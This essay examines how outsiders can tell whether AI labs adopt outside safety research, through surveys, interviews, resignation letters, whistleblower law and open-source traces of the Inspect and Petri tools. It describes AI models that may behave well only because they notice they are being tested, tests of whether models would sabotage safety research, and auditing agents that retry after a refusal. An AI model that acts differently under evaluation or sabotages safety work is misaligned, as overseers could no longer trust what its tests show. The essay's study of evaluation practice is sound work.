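- It asks trivial questions about working life that only someone inside these organisations should be able to answer.
- After the survey closes, it removes responses whose answers contradict each other in ways that suggest bad faith.

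Each check has a weakness. People can forward a link, former employees will remember the trivia, and a careful impostor will avoid contradictions. Together the checks should still remove most casual fakes. They also seem to conflict slightly with AIWI's promise to collect no metadata, since it says elsewhere that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". It presumably means timing and navigation, not identifying information, but the wording might still put off a nervous employee.

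How much a few impostors matter depends on the question. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 lab employees and 10 outsiders answer a survey, and 45 of the employees say they would hesitate to raise a concern. Even if all 10 outsiders say the same, the result rises only from 50% to 55%. Now suppose the question is whether the respondent's lab uses a certain safety method. Only three employees know that it does and answer yes, so if five outsiders also answer yes because of a rumour, five of the eight positive answers are worthless as evidence. If the checks catch eight of the 10 outsiders, including four of those five, only one of the four remaining positive answers comes from an outsider. That is a big improvement, but a reader would still want to hear from someone whose job is known.

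AIWI's survey is not about research uptake, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI says it will publish a report, but it tells participants that it doesn't compare or rank companies, so they gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. A survey about research uptake could follow the same rule, but it would then be little help to an outsider who wants to know what a particular lab does.

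The alternative is to send the questions to the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, did this for its 2026 index, and five of the nine companies completed the questionnaire. An official answer is clearly attributable to the company, which can ask its own teams before it replies, as Mansfield's executives did. Outsiders can also hold the company to what it says. But its lawyers and press officers may review the answer first, and a company that knows it is being graded has a reason to present itself well. The four companies that didn't reply may have had something to hide, or may just have had nobody with time to fill in the form, so their silence is very weak evidence about whether they use a particular piece of research.

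A lab's official answer is most useful when the claim is narrow and checkable, such as "we ran this test on this model before release". An employee's account is more useful for learning whether anyone paid attention to the result.

### Why an honest answer can be wrong

Lab employees mostly know what their own team does. Suppose a lab has 30 teams of equal size, one of which uses the method in question, and nobody outside that team knows about it. An interviewer who talks to 10 employees picked at random has about a 29% chance of meeting someone from the right team (1 − (29/30)^10). In the other 71% of cases, all 10 will truthfully say that they have never heard of the lab using it. "Not that I know of" from someone on another team should therefore barely change a reader's mind. Field and colleagues spoke to seven current lab staff across as many as five companies, which was reasonable for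 collecting opinions but would be too few for finding a method this way. It is better to work out which team would use the method and approach someone there.

People also lose track of where ideas come from. Inoculation prompting, for example, asks a model to cheat during training. An Anthropic employee who learned it from a colleague would truthfully name the colleague as the source, but might not know whether the colleague got it from the fellows' project, Tan's paper or their own experiments. A researcher who had tried something similar before the papers appeared in October 2025 may now call it by the published name, and eventually misremember one of the papers as the source.

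Politeness is probably the biggest danger when the inventor conducts the interview. Few people enjoy telling a researcher that her two years of work made no difference. It is easier to say "Yes, we found your paper really helpful", which may even be true in the sense that somebody enjoyed reading it.

Suppose a method's inventor asks lab staff whether it has been useful. On teams that used it, 90% say yes, but 45% on other teams also say yes, out of kindness. A yes is then twice as likely if the team used the method, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Now suppose a neutral interviewer asks which published work has affected the team's training, without naming any. Perhaps only 30% of staff whose team used the method would mention it, but only 2% of the others would, which gives a ratio of 15. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the team used the method should raise it to 33% after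 the polite yes, or to 79% after the unprompted mention. If the method doesn't come up, the reader should lower it only to about 15%, because people forget things. These figures are made up, but an unprompted mention is probably much stronger evidence than agreement, and a failure to mention the method is probably only weak evidence against its use.

Finding interviewees through personal contacts can make this worse. A researcher who can reach lab staff only through friends will mostly hear from people who like her or her work.

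### A short model interview

The best way to reduce these errors is to ask about particular events. When a tool came up, the interviewers in *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* asked how the participant chose it, whether they built it, adapted it or used it as it was, and what they did after seeing the results. They also asked about tools the participant had considered and rejected. These questions would need only small changes to suit a safety method.

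Suppose someone wants to know whether a lab has used inoculation prompting. The interviewer should not be one of the inventors, and the person interviewed should work on training, where the method would be used. The interviewer begins by asking them to leave out anything confidential, including the names of unreleased models, details of the data and results. "I can't say" is an acceptable answer to every question, and the interviewer promises not to treat it as a hidden yes. Then come six questions:

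1. Which published research, if any, has changed how your team handles training data that rewards cheating?
2. When did you first hear of inoculation prompting, and from whom or what? The month is enough. If you have an old message or note about it, please look before answering.
3. Did your team decide anything differently because of it? Was the decision about a side experiment, testing, training, deployment or something else?
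4. What else was your team considering at the time? If nobody outside had published the method, would you have had something as good at about the same time, a few months later, or more than a year later?
5. Which parts of this did you see yourself, and which did you hear from colleagues?
6. Who else was involved in the decision, and would you ask them whether they are willing to talk to me separately?

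The opening question doesn't name the method, so that the person has a chance to bring it up unprompted. The interviewer should write down the answer before asking the next question, because any mention of the method after that could be mere agreement.

Dates can rule out some explanations of how a team learned a technique. If the team was using it in the summer of 2025, they can't have learned it from papers published that October, though they could still have heard about it in conversation. A date in early 2026 would fit either paper, which is why the interviewer also asks for the source.

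The question about decisions is meant to distinguish using research from being interested in it. Broad categories let people answer without describing the decision, just as the five bands in the Carnegie Mellon survey let managers report how much research they used without describing any project. Someone who says the team discussed the paper but changed nothing has still given a useful answer.

The question about alternatives comes from Mansfield, but uses shorter delays because AI research moves fast. The answer will still be partly guesswork. It is more believable if the person can say what the team was about to do instead, such as filtering the cheating out of the data, than if they only say the paper was essential.

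The second person should answer the same questions without hearing the first person's answers. It helps if the second person learned of the decision differently, perhaps by approving the training run or arguing for the alternative. Two people who heard about it in the same staff talk are not much better than one. It is normal for two people to agree on the decision but remember different months. If one remembers a decision and the other remembers only a discussion, the interviewer should assume that the method was only discussed until a dated note or a third person settles it.

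## What do departures and whistleblower accounts reveal?

People who have left a lab can talk about it without worrying what their manager will think, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company). Several have published their reasons for leaving under their own names. These accounts attract a lot of attention, but they may not show how a lab treats safety research in general.

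What a reader can learn depends on what each account is about. It may describe the company's general culture, the resources that safety teams got, a particular decision, or the use of a particular method. Only a statement about a method bears directly on uptake. Six accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic, two from 2024 and four from 2026, sort like this:

| Who left | Main subject | Detail closest to uptake |
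|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Culture and resources | His own team's work on an early product |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Readiness for advanced AI, freedom to publish | Testing by outsiders, early system cards |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Culture and personal values | Defences against bioterrorism that went into production |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | A decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT | The decision itself, which was not about safety research |
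| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Culture and risk at two labs | What staff believe about the risk |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Culture and lack of expertise | His role in 12 safety reports |

### Culture, resources and decisions

Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. When he resigned, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). This is a judgement about a whole company, and two honest employees who saw the same events could disagree about it.

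His complaint about resources is easier to check. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the Superalignment team, and Leike wrote that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later summarised a New Yorker investigation which found that the team got only about 1–2%. If that is right, the team got at most a tenth of what was promised. It couldn't have tried many ideas on large models, whoever thought of them. The shortage is therefore some evidence against uptake of methods that need a lot of compute, but hardly any against uptake of methods that need little, such as changing a line of instructions in the training data.

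In his thread, Leike also recalled with pride that his team had launched InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that used people's ratings of its answers to learn to follow instructions. So even someone who resigns in protest can mention a method that went into a product. But OpenAI had already described InstructGPT in a paper, and the team that launched it worked at OpenAI.

A complaint about a lab's culture, such as Leike's post about OpenAI, might be very important for judging the lab, but it should probably do little to change a reader's mind about whether the lab adopted a particular method. Suppose a lab that neglects safety adopts 20% of the useful methods that outsiders publish, and a lab that takes safety seriously adopts 40%. A reader who can't tell which kind of lab OpenAI is would put the chance that it adopted any one of these methods at 30%. If Leike's post makes the reader 70%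 sure that OpenAI neglects safety, the chance falls to 26% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied at the time that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. He was vaguer when he later explained why safety researchers had left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. He also said that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or "at least safety-adjacent projects". He did not say in either statement which research the company used.

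Brundage led OpenAI's work on "AGI readiness", meaning how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches people at most tasks. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, listed him among the safety specialists who had left. His own explanation was less hostile than that suggests. He said that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and that OpenAI had offered to support his new work. He also mentioned helping to build the company's external red-teaming programme and its first system cards. Outside researchers might care about these practices because they give outsiders some access to the company's work, but they don't show that OpenAI acted on any particular finding.

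Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that her New York Times article objected to the ads because users had entrusted ChatGPT with an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig doubted that such promises would last. Her account is far more specific than Leike's remark about culture, and a reader can check that the ads exist. An equally specific account of a safety method from a departing researcher ("we tested this and dropped it in March") would be excellent evidence. But Hitzig could be specific partly because OpenAI had already announced the ads. Labs rarely announce that they have dropped a training method, so an employee who wrote about that would have to reveal confidential information.

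### The man who oversaw the safety reports

David Robinson should know better than most people why a system card leaves things out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as the former leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese account of his essay, says he led the drafting of the current framework, which is a slightly stronger claim.

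The Atlantic published the essay under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The press accounts mention the 12 reports mainly to show that Robinson knew the company well. He then says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. In these accounts, he doesn't describe how his team chose which methods to include in a report, who checked the text, or when the team credited outside researchers. The essay is therefore weak evidence about research uptake, despite Robinson's former job.

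Two of Robinson's criticisms affect how to read the reports. He argues that a model which scores well on safety tests may not behave well in the real world, because it may notice that it is being tested. This is a reason to doubt what a good result means, but not whether OpenAI ran the test. He also says that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", with few chances to think about major changes. It is a plausible guess, though not one Robinson makes, that people writing in a hurry are more likely to forget a credit, as Anthropic did when it left CAIS out of a system card for two days.

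OpenAI has partly confirmed the point about speed. When Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left in 2026, its research chief Mark Chen said the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened. Gizmodo quotes him adding that this made safety work harder to coordinate. After Robinson's essay, Josh Achiam, who spent almost nine years at OpenAI, agreed with its main criticism that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Chen's remark is better corroboration because he still spoke for the company and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, whereas Achiam had also left and was giving an opinion.

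OpenAI told Reuters that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had shelved a launch that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The company also said it was working more with outside testers. That remark is probably more useful to someone who builds safety tests than anything in the press accounts of the essay, though it mentions no specific tester or test.

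### A defence that went into production

Sharma's letter is the most relevant of the six. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and planned to study poetry after leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* calls the letter cryptic and quotes its warning that "the world is in peril", as well as his remark that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

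In a less famous passage, Sharma lists what he was glad to have done at Anthropic, including developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting them into production. Production is near the top of the ladder of uptake. His account is first-hand, and because he was leaving with evident misgivings, he had little reason to flatter the company. Like anyone, though, he had a reason to feel that his two years there had been worthwhile.

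The letter doesn't name the defences, but one likely candidate is Constitutional Classifiers, a method from a 2025 paper with Sharma as first author. The method uses a written list of what is and isn't allowed to generate artificial examples, then trains filters on them to block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was using classifiers of this kind to protect Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, so the letter adds little to the public evidence that Anthropic used the method. According to the letter, the researchers also helped deploy their work, which makes it more likely that the deployed version came from their research rather than a separate engineering effort.

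All of this could have happened entirely inside Anthropic, so it isn't yet evidence about outside research. One possible link to outside work is the jailbreak defence that Anthropic's recruitment page credits to a fellow. It closely matches the one in *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Alwin Peng and colleagues, with Sharma as the last-named author. If Sharma counted that technique among his defences, his letter and the recruitment page both support the same case of uptake. The two sources would not be fully independent, because both come from people who were at Anthropic and either worked closely with the fellow or benefited from the story. But a departing researcher has different reasons for telling it than a company that is recruiting.

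Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for Sharma's research, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. This doesn't contradict the passage about production, but it limits what he can vouch for. He would know whether his own team's defences went into use, but he may not know what other teams added to them or later replaced.

### What Anthropic staff confirmed

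Outsiders can rarely check an account of life inside a lab. Coxon's was unusual because two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of it within days of his resignation. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

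The two colleagues were Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that people at the company really believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Marks, who said he was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more worried. He said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building, which is similar to what Coxon had said about the race.

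There is good evidence that senior people at Anthropic hold these beliefs, and fairly good evidence that competition affects what the company does. But the two colleagues confirmed only parts of the post. As Nolan reports them, neither man confirmed what Coxon said about OpenAI's staff, and they were in a poor position to do so.

None of the confirmed statements was about the use of outside research. Marks came closest when he wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He had advised the fellows who worked on inoculation prompting, so he may well have known which methods Anthropic uses and where they came from. But he was writing to warn the public about extinction, and a list of training methods would have been out of place. An outsider would learn more by asking him directly about one method than by reading another general warning.

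### Who writes and who keeps quiet

People who leave a lab in protest have a reason to write about what went wrong. Someone who was happy there and saw the lab adopt good ideas from universities will probably just announce a new job, if they leave at all. Published accounts therefore suggest that more departing staff saw labs neglect outside research than actually did.

Suppose 100 safety researchers leave the labs over a few years. Twenty think that their lab ignored useful research, and five of those publish an account. The other 80 were satisfied, and two of them publish one. Five of the seven published accounts, or 71%, then describe neglect, although only 20% of the people who left would have said the same. (These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is realistic.)

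Departures and public accounts can also understate neglect. Unhappy employees may stay because they like their colleagues, need the money or hope to change the company from inside, and many who do leave say nothing in public. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), but far fewer had published essays about it. 华尔街见闻 reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for alleged leaks just before Robinson's essay appeared, which probably discouraged others from sharing details.

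We don't know which of these biases is larger, so counting resignations is a bad way to estimate how often labs use safety research. Looking at what a particular person was able to see is more useful.

Even people who speak out may have to be vague. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few details. The letter did lack details, but one would also expect that if confidentiality agreements limited what they could say.

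Departure essays are also written to persuade general readers, who want to know whether AI is dangerous, not who invented a particular filter. Robinson hired a public relations firm to help him deal with the attention, and some critics see the run of public resignations as an organised campaign for regulation. An essay can still be true even if its author had professional help. If a lab uses a method, perhaps one departure essay in 50 would name it. An essay that doesn't name it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so a reader who thought it 50% likely that the lab uses the method should lower that to 49.5%.

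### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects some whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It forbids companies from punishing them for certain reports of wrongdoing or danger, or from using contracts to prevent those reports.

The protection has three main limits:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models may not count.
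- The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superior, or a colleague in the same protected group with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. An essay in The Atlantic doesn't qualify.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's safety and transparency rules.

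The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

Ordinary information about research methods would almost never meet these conditions. If an Anthropic employee told a university group that the company trains its models with the group's method and has never credited it, the employee might be exposing unfair treatment but not a danger to the public. SB 53 doesn't require a company to say where its ideas came from, and it doesn't cover disclosures to a university group.

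SB 53 offers some help in exposing a company that says it uses a safeguard and doesn't. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If an employee in the covered group knew that the company had published such a statement about a biological-weapons filter, she could report it to the attorney general with the law's protection. The law offers almost no help in revealing research that a lab has adopted without saying so.

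Even a protected report may not reach outside researchers. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general is to publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. The law also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the person who reported each month on the investigation. This channel may well make a lab safer, but its results stay inside the company.

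### Testimony under oath

Court testimony avoids some of the problems with essays. Lying under oath is a crime, opposing lawyers can challenge the witness, and a court can order a company to hand over messages from the time. If a manager testified that her team adopted a method after reading a certain paper, and her emails supported her, that would be about the best evidence of uptake an outsider could get.

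But witnesses answer lawyers' questions, which are chosen to help one side's case. In Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk accused the company he had co-founded of abandoning its charitable mission. A broken promise about computing power for safety could matter in a dispute like that, but who first thought of a training technique would hardly matter. The absence of testimony about a method is therefore almost no evidence that OpenAI didn't use it. A patent or trade-secret case would be more promising, because the two sides may argue about where a method came from and who knew of it when.

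## What can shared code and open-source tools show?

Interviews and resignation letters depend on what people remember and are willing to reveal, whereas programmers keep records to make their software work rather than to impress anyone. They list the other programs their software needs, and GitHub, the website where many of them share code, logs who changed which line and when. Much AI safety software is open-source, meaning anyone may read, copy and alter it, so outsiders can search these records for signs that a lab uses somebody's work.

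Two tools, Inspect and Petri, show how much such a search can find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, released Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, in May 2024. Petri is the automated testing tool that came out of Anthropic's fellowship.

### The traces that code leaves

In the documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test has three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that grades it. Inspect also does a lot of the dull work, such as keeping a record of each run and giving the model a sealed-off computer on which to try out code. A lab that used a tool like this could leave six kinds of trace in public:

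| Trace | What it is | How it could appear without uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | One program requires another in order to run | The program was a side experiment, or nobody removed the requirement after the team stopped using the tool |
| Contribution from a lab employee | A change that the employee made to the tool's code | The employee wrote it in spare time, or in a previous job |
| Bug report | A public message that something in the tool doesn't work | Somebody tried the tool for an afternoon and gave up |
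| Copied repository, or "fork" | A user's own copy of the whole project | The user wanted to suggest one small correction |
| Licence notice | Text that the tool's authors require people to keep in any copy they pass on | The tool came inside a large bundle of software, and the lab never runs it |
| Download count | The number of times that computers fetched the tool | Automated systems fetched it again and again |

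A high download count can be weak evidence that many people use a tool. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page of statistics from about September 2025, lists 1.94 million downloads of Inspect in a month. depscope's *inspect-ai* lists 3.3 million a week for the summer of 2026. Far fewer people than that test AI models, but many software teams have a server that reinstalls everything their program needs each time someone changes the code. If one team's server does this 200 times a day (an invented figure), it adds about 6,000 downloads a month, and about 320 such teams would account for the whole 2025 figure. The counts also don't identify who downloaded the tool, so they can't show whether Google DeepMind did.

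Fork counts have a similar problem. Inspect had 286 forks in the same statistics, and 155 accounts had proposed changes to its code. Outsiders normally have to fork a project before they can propose a change, so many of the forks probably belong to those contributors.

Occasionally someone explains what a copy was for. Arcadia Impact maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. In Arcadia's appeal for funding, a UK AISI employee mentions that CAISI, UK AISI's counterpart in the US government, based its version of the Cybench test on the copy in Inspect Evals. The employee's explanation is good evidence of use, and much stronger than the copy alone would have been.

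Automatic counts can also be too low. Ecosyste.ms listed no other packages or repositories that depended on Inspect, although Inspect Evals already contained more than 90 tests written for it.

### From a fellowship to a non-profit

To use Petri, a researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, simulating a user and the results of any tools. If the model under test refuses, the auditor goes back and tries another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it reported a trial on 14 models with 111 seed instructions.

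Anthropic has since stated that Petri was developed in its fellows programme and has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is about as direct a statement of uptake as outside researchers can expect, because it names the tool, its purpose and the models, and describes repeated use, which is the top of the ladder.

The origin of Petri is less clear than that statement suggests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) credits MATS as well as the company's own fellowship, and MATS lists Petri as the work of one of its fellows, Isha Gupta. Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops the tool, traces it to Anthropic's alignment team and doesn't mention the fellows. All of these descriptions can be true, because fellows work under lab staff, but someone who read only Meridian's would class Petri as internal research.

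At the launch, Anthropic also wrote that it had been building automated auditing agents "over the past year", or since about October 2024, some five months before its first fellows were due to start. It had already used such agents to test Claude 4. The fellows therefore helped build a tool for work the lab was already automating, and Anthropic would probably have continued automated audits without them, perhaps with software it never released. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported that Anthropic had tested Claude 4 with Petri, but Anthropic had written only that it used auditing agents.

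According to Anthropic, UK AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* confirms that the institute uses the tool, and describes testing software it built on top of Petri to see whether models would sabotage safety research. The paper is better evidence of this use than Anthropic's remark because it comes from the tool's user rather than its maker.

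In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. The package page for *Inspect Petri* links version 3.0.9 to an exact state of the code in Meridian Labs' repository, so anyone can confirm who publishes Petri without relying on a press release.

Here is what each link in this history rests on:

| Link | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Fellows helped to develop Petri | Statements by Anthropic and MATS |
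| Anthropic tests each new Claude model with Petri | Anthropic's statement |
| UK AISI built sabotage tests on Petri | UK AISI's own account, and Anthropic's |
| Meridian Labs now publishes Petri | Code: the package record |
| Petri requires Inspect | Code: the commands that run it |

Anthropic's use of Petri is the most important link for judging whether a lab took up outside work, but the only evidence for it is the company's own statement. The claim is still fairly credible because it covers every model since a named one, so a single system card describing a different method could embarrass the company.

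### How a government tool got into Anthropic's tests

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* doesn't run without Inspect. According to its documentation, users start an audit with the command "inspect eval", and its sample program begins by loading Inspect. In the notes for version 3.0.8, Meridian Labs records a change to match Inspect's latest way of compacting long conversations, so someone is actively keeping the two programs compatible.

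This is weak evidence about Anthropic's choices, however, because Meridian Labs also helps to develop Inspect, so we would expect it to run Petri on Inspect. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, and PyPI's *JJ Allaire* lists two Petri add-ons among his software packages.

More importantly, Petri apparently needed Inspect while Anthropic was in charge of it. When Petri launched in October 2025, The Decoder reported that it was based on Inspect. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) also describes Petri as built on Inspect. Its experiments used Petri 2.0, the last major version before the transfer.

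The UK government's software probably reached Anthropic's safety assessments in three steps. UK AISI published Inspect, Petri's developers built Petri on it, and Anthropic tested its models with Petri. Nobody in charge of a model's release had to decide to adopt a British government framework. An employee who reads Petri's results before a launch may not know that Inspect produced the log.

Anthropic may not run the public version of Petri, which is the weak point in inferring that its assessments use Inspect. Petri 2.0 introduced a realism classifier, which checks the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite when one is too implausible. Anthropic wrote that the design was similar to classifiers in its "internal auditing tools" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The company therefore had internal tools with a feature that the public Petri lacked until January 2026. These could be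 a private version of Petri that still needs Inspect, or separate software used alongside Petri. If a reader is 95% sure that Petri is part of the assessments and 80% sure that the version Anthropic runs needs Inspect (both figures invented), the chance that the assessments use Inspect through Petri is 76%.

Even then, Anthropic would be using Inspect only as infrastructure. It wouldn't necessarily run any of the more than 200 ready-made tests that come with Inspect, or act on UK AISI's findings. The counterfactual influence is probably modest too. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had written its own framework before it switched to Inspect, and it expected the switch to save months of work on some features. Without Inspect, Petri's developers would presumably have found or written another framework, and Petri might have come out a bit later.

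UK AISI's research has had a more interesting influence on Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) noticed that the auditor often invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake results. They replaced these with a fixed set of tools imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it judged the institute's version less like a test in 74% of comparisons.

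They also distinguished two reasons why a model might suspect a test. The task itself may be suspicious, as when somebody gives the model unusual power, or the surroundings may be unconvincing. Anthropic credits them with this distinction in its account of Petri 2.0 and used it to decide what the realism classifier should remove. The classifier targets implausible users and inconsistent tools, but a strange task may have to stay because it is the point of the test. Together, the classifier and rewritten seed instructions produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested.

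This is a clear case of a lab using an outside team's idea to improve a test, and we know about it because Anthropic cited the work. The code contains the filter but couldn't have shown where the idea came from. The filter is off by default in the current version, so a copy of Petri on Anthropic's servers wouldn't by itself show whether Anthropic uses the filter.

### Do labs use Inspect directly?

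Several websites say that frontier labs, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used Inspect to test models before release, but they give no source. The claim is plausible, but websites copy from each other, so finding it on several is not much stronger evidence than finding it on one.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial, the advantages and drawbacks Apollo weighed, and its plan to retire its old framework and build all new tests with Inspect. Apollo says it was sceptical at first, partly because moving its existing tests could take weeks. No frontier lab appears to have published anything similar about Inspect.

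UK AISI would be in a good position to know whether frontier labs use Inspect, its open-source evaluation tool, and it has good reason to publicize well-known users. Its 2026 *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names Apollo Research, quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations, and mentions other government institutions, but it doesn't name a frontier lab as a user.

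That is some evidence against the websites' claim, but it is weaker than it looks. By February 2026, UK AISI's list of Inspect extensions included Petri under Anthropic's name. The Playbook announcement doesn't mention this, although it was an obvious way to connect Inspect with a famous lab. Since the announcement omits a public connection, it could easily omit a confidential one too. The websites' claim is unsupported, but it hasn't been shown to be false.

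Another approach is to look for lab employees among the more than 240 people who have contributed to Inspect. The older Ecosyste.ms statistics list the 15 accounts that had proposed the most changes and the 15 that had filed the most bug reports and requests. Several account names end in abbreviations for UK AISI or a British government department, but none contains the name of a frontier lab. Most contributors had done very little. Three accounts, two of which appear to be Allaire's, had proposed 1,000 of the 1,613 changes, and a program that updates dependencies automatically had proposed another 33.

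The most promising account name is kaifronsdal, which had filed 11 reports. Kai Fronsdal is the first author of Petri, so the reports could reflect heavy use of Inspect at Anthropic. But MATS, his former fellowship, remarks in *Kai Fronsdal*, "Not sure if he works there", and an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell from an account name. He could also have run into the bugs during a 2024 project in which, according to MATS, he measured how well frontier models reason about themselves. The dates of the reports would help distinguish these explanations, since 2024 would fit the earlier project and the months before October 2025 would fit Petri.

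A contributor's connection to a lab can be misleading. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact listed an engineer who was going to spend four to eight hours a week on Inspect Evals alongside contract work for Anthropic. Arcadia was paying him to improve the tests, so his changes would not show that Anthropic ran them.

The opposite mistake is to assume that code supporting a lab's product came from that lab. Inspect works with Google's Gemini command-line agent and with Gemini's ability to operate a computer. Anthony Duong, an independent programmer with a small grant, contributed both features during seven months of work on Inspect and related projects. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix at the end of October for an error that occurred with Claude models Inspect didn't recognise. Anyone who tests Claude with Inspect needs such errors fixed, so the entry doesn't show that Anthropic uses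 Inspect.

Contributions would be more convincing if several employees of the same lab had made them over many months, from their work accounts, to solve problems that only arise when a company tests models on a large scale. A single documentation fix by someone whose profile names a lab should hardly count.

### What the public record misses

The biggest gap in this evidence is private copies. Inspect has an MIT licence, which allows a company to download, change and run the code without telling anyone. The company has to keep the licence notice in any copy, but outsiders won't see the notice if the company never passes the software on. Most serious use inside a lab is probably private in this way, so finding no trace of a tool in a lab's public code is only weak evidence that the lab doesn't use it.

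Even an organisation with no commercial secrets can leave a tool out of its published reports. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports tests of newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The institute had built its earlier set of tests on Petri. It says it has since improved and expanded that set, but the post doesn't mention Petri. The institute probably still uses the tool and didn't think it worth mentioning in a post about results.

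A lab can also rebuild a method without taking any code. UK AISI did this when it imitated Anthropic's Claude Code. Souly and colleagues intercepted the requests that Claude Code sent to Anthropic's servers, worked out its tools and how it managed long conversations, and wrote their own version. A search for shared code might well have missed the connection, and we know of it because they described what they did. Labs can usually rebuild a method from a published paper more easily than that. Inoculation prompting needs only an extra instruction in the training data, so there is no code to install or fork. Code searches are much better suited to large tools, which take a lot of work to rewrite, than to simple ideas, even though a simple idea may have more effect on how a model behaves.

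Finally, a genuine trace can still come from a side experiment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares ways of training a model to pick up a useful skill without a harmful habit. For part of the comparison, the researchers used Petri to run 20 audits of each model, of 10 turns each. They then pooled the 50 most worrying prompts from each of several models and tried the whole pool on every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. A search of the project's code would find Petri and an Anthropic model together, but the audits had nothing to do with approving a Claude model for release.

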